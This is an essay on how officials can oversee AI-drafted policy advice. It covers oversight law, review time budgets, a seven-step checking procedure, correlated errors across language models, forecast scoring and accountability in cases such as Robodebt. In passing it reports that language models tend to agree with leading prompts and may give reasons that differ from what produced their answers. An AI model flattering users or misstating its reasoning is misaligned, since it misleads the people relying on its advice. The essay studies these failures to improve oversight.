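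Authority can exist only on paper. Poland's employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups. Its advisers were formally allowed to override the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

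Even a reviewer with real authority may not want to use it. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but many processed them without proper review because managers set volume targets. The EDPS also describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than discriminatory ones and tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. Specialists who soften bad news for a minister are under similar pressure.

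Acceptance rates can't show whether reviewers meet these conditions. Spanish police followed the recommendations of Viogén, a tool that estimates the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That could reflect either deference to the tool or good advice. Some official guidance treats constant agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated, but if managers respond by expecting more refusals, reviewers will refuse more advice, including good advice.

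The evidence for these conditions comes mainly from failures in which at least one was missing. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework on paper to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found some real problems. In hiring, for instance, two designated overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other, and the same could easily happen with a note that six people have to sign. But Gaube and colleagues did not measure whether organisations that meet the conditions catch more errors.

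### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act includes several of these conditions, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design such systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, particularly when a system provides "information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons", as AI advice does. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. This list does not mention time, although a generous reading of "support" could include it.

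These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For products covered by Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Annex III covers uses such as assessing people's eligibility for public benefits, but not forecasting inflation or summarising evidence for a minister.

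In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* lists seven, including testing before deployment, training for staff, human oversight, and appeals. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements but must publish the waiver. If high-impact AI performs inadequately, the agency needs a plan to stop using it until it complies, according to OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

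AI counts as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. According to the National Law Review, that effect must be "on rights or safety". A memo recommending looser rules on drinking water might qualify if its central estimate came from AI, but a note on interest rates probably would not. An agency can also argue that AI was only one of several inputs, which is usually true of policy advice and hard for outsiders to check.

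| Rule | What it requires of human oversight | Whether it covers internal policy advice |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | With exceptions, no significant decision about a person based solely on automated processing | No, because it protects people subject to individual decisions |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Systems that people can understand, override and stop, and overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Only if the system is high-risk |
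| US memorandum M-25-21 | Training, oversight and a way to intervene in high-impact AI | Sometimes, if AI is a principal basis for action affecting rights or safety |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, 2021 version | Human intervention points and a human final decision where the impact is high | It would add little, since a person already decides |

Green quotes the Canadian directive as it stood in 2021. He also quotes 2020 guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, under which a decision still counts as automated if a person has merely "rubber-stamped" it. This guidance is stricter than simply requiring a human to make the decision, but it interprets the same Article 22, so it also concerns decisions about individuals. Most of these rules don't cover a minister's policy note, so an institution that wants meaningful oversight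 of AI advice generally has to set its own rules. Articles 14 and 26 would be a reasonable starting point, with an added requirement that there be enough time for oversight.

### Two hundred notes in twenty hours

Suppose an official has 20 hours to clear 200 notes that analysts have drafted with AI. She is an experienced economist and has formal authority to reject any of them. That gives her six minutes for each note. If a note is 1,000 words long and she reads 250 words a minute, reading it takes four minutes and leaves two for everything else.

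Two minutes may be enough for the reviewer to check a note that only reports last month's official statistics, because she can compare the figures with the release. It is not enough to open the main source behind a recommendation, let alone to phone someone who knows whether a large employer is about to close. Her own knowledge helps less than it should, because 200 notes will cover many subjects she does not know well, and for most of them she has only the text in front of her.

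The lack of time also weakens her authority. If she needs half an hour to explain to an analyst why a note is not good enough, each rejection uses up the time she has for five other notes. Ten rejections would take a quarter of her 20 hours. This pressure could lead her to approve notes she has doubts about, even if she is hardworking and not afraid of her minister.

She could instead skim every note for two minutes and spend a further 20 minutes on each of 40. If 20 of the 200 notes contain a serious error and she picks the 40 at random, she will on average look closely at only four of the faulty ones. She would do better to pick the notes where an error would do the most harm. She might not find more errors, but the ones she finds will matter more. The EDPS similarly recommends heavier sampling where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. A small random sample is still worth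 keeping, because otherwise nobody will learn how many errors there are in the notes considered low-risk.

If every note needs half an hour, 200 notes take 100 hours, which is the work of five such officials. If the ministry will not pay for four more, it should at least tell the minister which notes the official only skimmed, because all 200 carry the same signature.

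## How to test a recommendation before acting on it

An official who has picked out a recommendation for a careful look can test it in seven steps:

1. Write down her own judgement before reading the AI's.
2. Find out what the analyst asked the system and what material it had.
3. Trace the important claims to their sources.
4. Put the question to the system again in other words, and once with the opposite slant.
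5. Get a second opinion.
6. Look up how earlier advice of the same kind turned out.
7. Ask which fact would reverse the recommendation, and check that fact.

Researchers have tested several of these steps, but none of the studies below tested the whole sequence. The first step has to come first because it must be done before reading the recommendation. The others can be reordered so that the quicker ones are done sooner.

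### Recording a judgement first

The official needs only a line or two to note what she would decide, or her own figure if the advice is a forecast, and how sure she is.

An official who makes her own estimate before seeing the advice can still be influenced by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave their own assessment of a case, then saw an AI system's and gave a final one. The usual measure of influence is the distance a person moves divided by the distance between her first estimate and the advice. A central bank governor who expected inflation of 2%, read a forecast of 3% and settled on 2.5% would score 0.5. The experts averaged 0.51, about halfway towards the AI's assessment, and moved further under time pressure.

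Moving halfway makes sense if the two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, because the midpoint is then the best guess. The written record shows the official how far she has moved, so she can ask why. If she can't name a fact in the note that was new to her, the prose may have persuaded her more than the evidence did.

A short delay can also help. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants who rated their trust in an AI system above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds before making a final decision. They relied on it less when it was wrong, and their accuracy improved.

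### Finding out what the system was working from

The official should ask the analyst for the prompt, the documents the system could search, and the parts of the note the system affected. The prompt may contain a leading question, which matters because language models tend to agree with the person asking. The best evidence for asking to see these is Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, in which showing people a chatbot's instructions roughly halved its persuasive effect.

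Staff may not want to tell an official that they used AI. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 people who work on or with AI in Britain's public sector. Several reported that local council staff were using ChatGPT secretly or unsafely, and one put the number of council users at well over a thousand a month. The official will probably get a more honest answer by asking "Which tools helped with this?" than by asking "Did you use AI?", which sounds like an accusation.

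### Tracing claims to their sources

Two public bodies have had to explain invented facts that somebody could have caught within minutes.

In October 2025, West Midlands Police recommended keeping fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a match at Aston Villa in Birmingham. The city's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the council on safety at sports grounds, agreed on 16 October. After public criticism, it reconsidered the matter on 24 October, and the police gave it a written report. According to this report, Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023.

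There was no such match. One interviewee traced the error to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination", according to *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) by Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary.

Anyone who traced the claim to its source by looking up West Ham's results for that date would have caught the error. Asking whether AI had been used should also have helped, but the police chief got the answer wrong. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) recounts that he told MPs in December that the match came from "social media scraping", and in January that his force did not use AI. He then wrote to correct himself. The Copilot search was unauthorised, and nobody had initially told him about it. Officials who want to know whether AI was used should therefore ask the person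 who wrote the passage.

The invented match first appeared eight days after the decision, so it did not cause the ban. But the Home Affairs Committee found that a police letter of 10 October already contained questionable claims, some of them from an AI search. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment. People also made errors of their own. The force's report claimed that 5,000 officers had policed a violent Maccabi match in Amsterdam, a claim the police chief later described as a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had deployed 1,200. To catch that error, the force would have had to ask the Dutch police to check its draft.

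The second case is from Australia, where the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind its compliance rules for people on benefits. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how a Sydney University researcher noticed that the report credited the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford with a book he had never heard of, and which did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

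Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that Australia's Department of Finance later released. Its team had used AI at the very end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and format the citations. The team had given the AI the complete list of sources. Staff then reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

Tracing each reference would have exposed the nonexistent book attributed to Crawford, because a library catalogue would have had no entry for it. Another reference gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. A journalist told the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations that Deloitte had cited this article for design principles, although it argued against excessive conditions on benefits. Only someone who opened the article would have noticed that. Asking how AI had been used might have helped less than expected, since few people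 would think to mention a tool that formatted the footnotes.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations asked Deloitte to return the last instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect its findings, but the department's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records a further corrected version in February 2026.

### How many claims to check

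Spot checks are a poor way to find a few false references. Suppose a report has 150 references and four are false. A reviewer who looks up 20 at random will miss all four 56% of the time. At a minute each, she could look up all 150 in two and a half hours.

Random samples are better for measuring how often an AI tool gets things wrong. A ministry could draw claims at random from several months of notes and compare each with its source. If a share p of all claims is wrong, the chance that n random claims contain no error is

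(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 2% of the claims were wrong, the probability of finding no errors in a sample of 150 would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 4.8%. If the ministry checks 150 claims and finds no errors, it can therefore rule out an error rate above 2% with 95% confidence.

| Claims checked, with no error found | Error rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 30 | Above 9.5% |
| 60 | Above 4.9% |
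| 150 | Above 2% |
| 300 | Above 1% |

Dividing three by the number of claims gives nearly the same answer unless the sample is very small. A single error among the 150 raises the limit from 2% to about 3.1%.

The calculation is valid only if the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If she misses a third of them, finding no errors in 150 claims rules out only an error rate above 3%. The claims must also be chosen at random. Checking whatever looks odd is a good way to find mistakes, but the ministry can't use the results to estimate how common they are.

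Even a tool that passes will produce faulty notes. If 2% of claims are wrong and the errors are independent, a note with 40 claims has a 55% chance of containing at least one error. The ministry can use the sample to judge whether the tool is good enough for routine work, but somebody still has to check the two or three claims on which a particular recommendation depends.

An advantage of this test is that a reviewer tracing a claim needs only the source, not an answer key. Jeni Tennison, who chairs an advisory panel on responsible AI for the British government, writes that language models are hard to evaluate, especially when public bodies have no collection of well-answered queries to compare with (Tennison, *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, 2026).

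### Running the question again

In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) measured how much an AI system's output depends on how it is set up. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, sorted 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the set-up. Some versions included worked examples, for instance, and one specified the historical period. The versions were about equally accurate when compared with human coders' labels, at 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions received different labels from different versions. When Yorke ran one version five times unchanged, 5.42% of the questions changed label at least once.

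In one of these questions, from 2006, an MP described a women's refuge in financial trouble. Five versions classified it as law and crime, and three as social welfare. Both labels are reasonable, but a minister looking at a chart of parliament's concerns would see only one of them. The five most common topics were the same in every version, but the top two were in reverse order in three of the versions.

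If the answer changes, the official therefore learns that the result depends on the wording, and she can ask which wording fits her question. She learns less if the answer stays the same. All eight versions agreed on 908 questions, but their shared label differed from the human coders' on 191 of those. The match with the human labels did rise from about 70% to 79% when all eight agreed. However, all eight versions were the same model, and some of the human labels may be wrong too.

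One way to test a recommendation is to ask the question again with the opposite framing. A governor who has read a note on why price pressure is fading can ask for one on why it is persisting. If the second note is worded just as confidently, the framing of the question probably determined both conclusions. She can then compare the evidence in the two notes. Yorke did not test opposite framings, so the support for this method comes from the experiments on sycophancy.

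An institution that plans to rerun or review only the outputs its AI system marks as uncertain should first test that rule on its own system. Yorke tried a rule that would send an output to a human reviewer if its confidence score fell below 0.99. The rule flagged 36% of outputs in the standard version but 0.9% when the model reasoned before answering, perhaps partly because the score was then taken at a point before the final answer.

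### Why a second model is a weak second opinion

If five advisers agree, it matters whether they would also have been wrong together. Suppose that n advisers are equally good and have no general bias. Each one's error has variance σ², a measure of its typical size, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Their average then has the error variance

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

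Inside the brackets, the first term adds up the advisers' own variances and the second adds up the covariances between pairs of advisers. With five advisers, the variance falls to 0.20σ² if they are independent (ρ = 0), but only to 0.68σ² if their correlation is 0.6. Adding more advisers at that correlation hardly helps, because the variance can't drop below ρσ², here 0.6σ².

Different language models' errors can be highly correlated. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 models 529 questions that can only be answered with a rough estimate. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, which makes thirty answers worth about 1.65 independent ones. Repeated answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so thirty were worth about 1.1. When the models read each other's answers and revised their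 own, the spread of the answers fell by 93% but the shared error barely changed. An official who saw only the final answers would have seen close agreement but not the shared error.

Those models were small, but better ones don't seem to be more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. This comparison may exaggerate the difference, partly because the human figure comes from other research. Also, two forecasters who both sensibly give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads will make exactly the same error.

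*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models playing a cooperative card game. Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 were all wrong together 1.66 times as often as the difficulty of the task would explain, while two weaker models showed no such excess.

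Shared errors also affect the common practice of asking one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, the judges scored less accurate models too highly because they marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistakes themselves.

A second model from another supplier, which Danielsson and Uthemann recommend, may still share the first model's errors. Kim and colleagues found more shared errors between models from the same company, but *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that a model's lineage did not predict them. An institution would therefore have to measure how often the models make the same errors on its own questions. It also shouldn't just choose the two most accurate models. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), the model whose removal would most hurt a group of forecasters was only the third most accurate, but its errors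 had little in common with the others'.

Specialised models can have the same weakness. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) looked at 28 forecasting models that contributed to a COVID-19 hub of America's Centers for Disease Control. Combining them improved the forecasts by 34%, but would have improved them by 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors unrelated.

Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that for 98.4% of the questions on a test of Colombian law, at least one of 15 models was right. But a majority vote got only 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When one model gives a different answer from the rest, the official should find out why and not just count votes.

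A person who knows the subject usually gives a better second opinion than another AI model. Suppose an economist and the AI each have an error variance of σ², and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. Averaging their estimates leaves an error variance of 0.60σ², whereas averaging the AI's estimate with that of an equally accurate second model, with a correlation of 0.77, would leave 0.89σ². The 0.2 is an assumption, and it becomes much less plausible if the economist has read the AI's note first, so the official should send her the question without the AI's answer.

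### Checking the track record

The Brier score measures how good a set of probability forecasts was. Each forecast is a probability p, and the outcome o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average of (p − o)² over all the forecasts. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Here is an invented example in which a central bank compares an AI system with a team of its economists:

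| Event | AI | Staff | Happened? | AI's squared error | Staff's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation is above 3% in June | 90% | 70% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Unemployment rises in the second quarter | 80% | 60% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The economy grows in the second quarter | 90% | 60% | No | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| House prices fall in July | 20% | 30% | No | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| A large retailer fails by August | 10% | 40% | No | 0.01 | 0.16 |
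| Brier score (average) | | | | 0.182 | 0.172 |

The AI came closer than the staff on four of the five events but scored slightly worse overall, because it gave a very high probability to growth that did not happen. The average of the two forecasts scores 0.164, better than either alone, which is a reason to keep the staff's forecast even where the AI's is about as good.

Five events are too few to show who forecasts better. In this example, the gap between the two squared errors varies by about 0.25 from one event to the next, so the bank would need roughly 100 events to detect a true average difference of 0.05. At four forecasts a year, that would take 25 years, so the bank should score many smaller predictions, such as monthly figures for separate industries.

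Both sides must record their forecasts on the same day, before anyone knows the outcome. Testing a language model on past events is risky because its training data may include the outcomes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* repeated its analysis without 154 of its 568 questions for this reason. ForecastBench, a public test that *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes, avoids the problem by using questions that are still open and scoring models and people as the answers come in. Its results can help a bank choose a model, but they don't cover the bank's own prompts and data.

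Most recommendations depend on forecasts. A proposal to merge two agencies, for example, may assume that costs will fall by 10% within two years. The official can ask for a probability and a date, and somebody can check the result later. The result will come too late to inform the merger decision, but it adds to a record of accuracy that officials can use to judge the next proposal.

### Asking what would reverse the advice

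Finally, the official asks which single fact would reverse the recommendation if it turned out differently. Then somebody checks that fact without using the AI.

An official can ask both the analyst and the system for the reasons behind a recommendation, but the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. A better test is to change a fact the recommendation is said to rest on and ask the system again. If a note recommends holding interest rates because wage growth is slowing, the analyst can tell the system that wage growth is speeding up. If the recommendation stays the same, wages were probably not the reason for it. If changing any other fact also makes no difference, the prompt may have fixed the conclusion from the start.

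In Birmingham, the claim to check was clearly the police's view of the disorder in Amsterdam, which was the "tipping point" for the ban, according to the Home Affairs Committee. The police had talked to the Dutch commanders in a single video meeting, which nobody recorded. Cooke notes that the force apparently did not speak to police in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently.

The evidence for this step is indirect. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which guided reflection, together with explanations from the AI, reduced over-reliance and made decisions more accurate. Guided reflection is related to asking what would change one's mind, but not the same.

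### Matching the checks to the decision

Nobody can take all seven steps for every note. The effort should depend on how much harm a wrong decision would do and how easily the institution could undo it.

| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | A reading list for a meeting: ask what the AI did and check one important claim | A minor figure in a published report: also trace every figure and reference |
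| **High stakes** | A pilot scheme: take the first four steps and set a date to review the results | A bank rescue: take all seven steps, with a second opinion from someone who has not seen the advice |

When it is unclear whether a recommendation needs checking, a rough calculation can settle the question. A check is worth doing if the chance of a serious error, times the chance that the check finds it, times the harm the error would do, is greater than the effort of checking. If 2% of notes contain a serious error and an hour's check finds half of those errors, the check is worth doing whenever such an error would take more than 100 hours of work to put right.

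The standard for the tool should vary in the same way. Yorke mentions a British government testing framework whose example threshold is that reviewers judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. That might be enough for sorting consultation responses into themes, but not for the figures in a bank rescue.

Checking sometimes uses up the time that AI saves. If AI saves an analyst four hours on a note and the full test takes five, the ministry has lost an hour. That is no reason to skip the test for a bank rescue, because a recommendation written entirely by people would need most of the same checks. The force's figure of 5,000 officers, for example, needed checking as much as the invented match did.

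Much of the work also doesn't have to be repeated for every note. Checking 150 random claims at five minutes each takes twelve and a half hours, or 45 seconds per note if the ministry produces 1,000 notes before the next upgrade. Yorke proposes a short assurance record for each use of AI, listing the model version and set-up, the test results, the shared errors, the person responsible and what would trigger further action. An official could look up the results and spend her time on the recommendation. Yorke acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether such records improve oversight.

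When a decision can't wait, the official can still write down her own view and make one phone call to check the fact that would reverse the advice. For routine notes, she can compare the time AI drafting saves with the time checking takes. If checking regularly takes longer, the analysts should write those notes themselves.

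## Who answers for a decision that AI advice shaped

Suppose a central bank leaves interest rates unchanged because a staff note concludes that price pressure is fading. A language model summarised the evidence for the note but left out the firms that were raising wages. Inflation then surges, and a parliamentary committee asks the governor who is responsible. The committee may want to know why the bank left rates unchanged, who should be punished, or what caused the mistake, and the answers may point to different people.

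### Explanation, punishment and cause

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a governor, and a forum, such as a parliament or a court. The actor has to explain and justify her conduct. The forum can question her and pass judgement, and she may face consequences. Publishing information alone does not meet this definition, because it gives no particular forum the chance to question the actor.

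The governor's position obliges her to explain the decision, even if she did nothing wrong. Whether she deserves a sanction depends on what she did and knew. An analyst who hid his use of a banned chatbot may deserve a sanction even if the governor doesn't. Causal responsibility is a matter of fact and extends to things nobody can blame, such as a software update that made the model's summaries shorter.

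Public bodies had trouble assigning responsibility for decisions long before AI. Bovens describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a policy that outsiders can't tell who did what. A forum such as a parliament can hold the whole organisation to account, or the person at the top, or every member, or each official for her own part. Parliaments usually choose the person at the top. Bovens thinks this is open to moral objections when punishment is involved, because the penalty may bear little relation to what that person did. It therefore seems reasonable for the person at the top to explain the decision, and for sanctions to depend on what each person contributed.

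### Why an AI system cannot answer for its advice

A committee could question the language model, but the reply might not give the real reasons for the advice, and the bank may have replaced the model since. The committee could condemn the advice and the bank could stop using the model, but as Danielsson pointed out, an AI system does not care about being held to account. Any consequences must therefore fall on a person or an organisation.

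The argument is strong on consequences but weaker on explanation. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, notes that people often can't accurately report what influenced their own judgements. An auditor can also give an AI system the same case a thousand times with one fact changed, which isn't practical with a human economist. Such tests can help find the cause of a mistake, but the bank still needs someone who can justify its choice to rely on the system.

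The argument also leaves open which person should answer for the decision. It could be the analyst, the reviewer, the chief economist or the governor, though the last person who signed is usually the easiest to find. A contract may make the supplier pay for some failures.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to the human operator nearest to an automated system, who takes the blame when it fails despite having little control over it. This protects the system's reputation rather than the operator's.

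One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, because they thought it had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also ignored a filter that kept clogging. Yet less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

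Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but that doesn't show that the operators deserved most of the blame. Green describes a similar shift of blame after the wrongful arrest in Detroit.

An official with 20 hours to clear 200 AI-drafted notes is in much the same position. If a minister makes an expensive mistake because of one of those notes, investigators will find her initials on it. Spatola warns that a reviewer can remain formally responsible while relying too heavily on the machine.

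Elish argues from a few famous accidents and the press coverage of them, so her article can't show how often blame falls on the wrong person. Her objection also defends the reviewer much better than the governor, who chose the AI system, set the deadlines and decided how many reviewers to employ. That is far more control than the operators at Three Mile Island had. An inquiry should ask whether the reviewer could have caught the error with the time, information and authority she had. If she couldn't, it should ask who decided not to give her what she needed.

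### What ministers knew about Robodebt

People at the top can also claim to have had less control than they did. Two welfare scandals show how hard it is to establish what they knew. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on simple arithmetic and the Dutch tax authority used a predictive model, so neither case involved a language model. In both, government lawyers had given a warning, but it did not stop the harm.

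Robodebt began in 2015 as a way to recover overpaid benefits. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with the income they had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher and they couldn't explain the difference, they received a demand for money. For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her average would be A$1,000, so the system would calculate A$1,000 of unreported income for each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

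The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reconstructs how the plan reached the cabinet. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then social services minister, approved further work on it. An earlier royal commission found that he knew at the time that the plan relied on averaging and that his own department thought it would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee on 25 March contained neither point. Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had told social services officials that the plan would no longer involve averaging, and had deleted the reference to it.

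The royal commission blamed Morrison for not making the "obvious inquiry" about why the legal problem had disappeared. The National Anti-Corruption Commission disagreed. The proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio, and the committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks. Its members worked from summaries by the Department of Finance, seldom looked at the attached proposals, and treated the department heads' signatures as a guarantee that the details were right. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reasoned that if Morrison had asked, he would probably have heard that his department now understood better how the plan complied with the law.

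That guess about a conversation that never took place is plausible, and it suggests that asking for reassurance is a poor test. A request for the legal advice itself would have been much harder to deflect, because lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the legislation. The Goulburn Post reported that the royal commission criticised a later minister, Christian Porter, for not ordering his department to produce any legal advice it had. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that competent independent legal advice would very likely have prevented the cabinet committee from approving the scheme without a change in the law.

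Australia got much explanation but few sanctions. The royal commission heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, and the government had already agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement. Morrison, by then prime minister, had apologised in June 2020, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found that two had acted corruptly: Withnell and Serena Wilson, a senior social services official who misled the ombudsman in 2017. Both have retired, and the anti-corruption commission referred neither for prosecution because their key admissions are inadmissible in a criminal court.

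It cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of the Department of Human Services. According to The Canberra Times, the royal commission had concluded that Campbell knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. The two bodies applied different tests, and an official can fail badly at her job without being corrupt. Justice Murphy, who ruled on the victims' class action in 2021, made a similar distinction. He wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but that it was "quite another thing" to prove they knew the scheme was unlawful.

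Investigators could link Withnell to the missing reference because people remembered the conversations and had kept the emails. If a language model had shortened the proposal and dropped the same reference, the ministers would have been just as badly informed. But there might have been no lie to uncover, and perhaps nobody would have remembered the missing sentence.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

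The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and often demanded that they repay a whole year's childcare benefits or more over small errors. A risk model helped to select which applications staff would check, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The size of the demands came instead from a harsh reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019.

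In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that it had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and parliament saw the memo only in 2020. The process for getting a specialist's warning to the people who could act on it failed, and better analysis would not have helped, because Palmen's advice was already correct.

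Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and Rutte also led the next one. A collective resignation shows that ministers accept political responsibility, but it doesn't identify who ignored the memo.

### Keeping a record before the decision

Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, argues that accountability has to begin well before the final decision. A board may keep all its formal authority while AI influences which risks and scenarios it considers. Responsibility then spreads across models, technical teams and policymakers, and it becomes much harder to say whose judgement a decision reflects, even when everyone knows who took it. She thinks this matters especially for central banks, because they are legally independent and are expected to explain themselves in return.

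Whenever AI plays a material role in an analysis, Mustacchi wants the institution to be able to reconstruct five things:

- what the system produced
- who reviewed the output
- what limitations they identified
- whether anyone questioned or overrode the result
- who took responsibility for using it

She doesn't ask central banks to publish every output, and she doesn't define what counts as a material role. One workable test is whether the advice might have been different without the AI. Correcting spelling would not count, but choosing which interviews to quote would.

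Her article gives no example of a central bank that failed to reconstruct its reasoning, but the Robodebt inquiries show how laborious reconstruction is when it starts years later. In March 2026, an Indian parliamentary committee asked that ministries keep records of AI-assisted actions and leave final decisions to designated officers, Deccan Herald reported.

A short file note can cover Mustacchi's list. This one is invented:

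| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Board meeting, 12 November: whether to hold the interest rate at 3% |
| What the system produced | A language model summarised 140 interviews with firms and concluded that wage pressure was easing. The prompt, model version and full output are attached. |
| Who reviewed it | A. Moreau, labour economist, 5 November, three hours. She read 30 of the interviews, chosen at random. |
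| Limitations | The interviews ended on 20 October, before the engineering pay deal. The summary gave small and large firms equal weight. |
| Questioned or overridden | Moreau rejected "easing" because 11 of her 30 firms reported faster wage growth. She changed it to "mixed". |
| Where it entered the advice | Paragraph 4 of the staff note. The board saw "mixed" and a footnote about the AI summary. |
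| Who took responsibility for using it | D. Okafor, chief economist, who signed the staff note. The board answers for the interest-rate decision. |

The prompt and model version, which are not on Mustacchi's list, are included because nobody could later repeat the test without them. The entry on overriding may be the most useful. The staff note contains only the word "mixed", so the bank would otherwise have no record that the AI's summary was wrong. The three hours matter too, because Caputo suggests that auditors look for officials who approve AI recommendations faster than anyone could check them.

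The note also offers some protection against becoming a crumple zone. If Moreau were given only ten minutes, she could write that down and name the person who set the deadline. Okafor would then have to decide whether to use the summary anyway.

Officials who expect an inquiry may write records to protect themselves, and useful entries can get lost among the cautious ones. Caputo describes a revision to an American air-quality standard that took three years and produced a 200-page explanation for changing one number. A file note should therefore fit on a page, and staff should complete it before anyone knows how the decision turned out.

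### What public law requires

Courts in many countries expect an official who holds a legal power to use her own judgement, to delegate the power only where the law allows, and often to give reasons. The details vary between legal systems, and most court rulings on automation involve individual cases rather than policy advice.

A minister uses her own judgement when she reads AI advice and agrees with it, but arguably not when she routinely signs whatever the system recommends. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax official used a computer template to produce a letter that seemed to waive the interest on a man's tax debt. Two of the three appeal judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The third dissented, noting that automation was already challenging this idea of what a decision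 is. The majority's view keeps decisions with human officials, but it was hard on the taxpayer, who had relied on an official letter.

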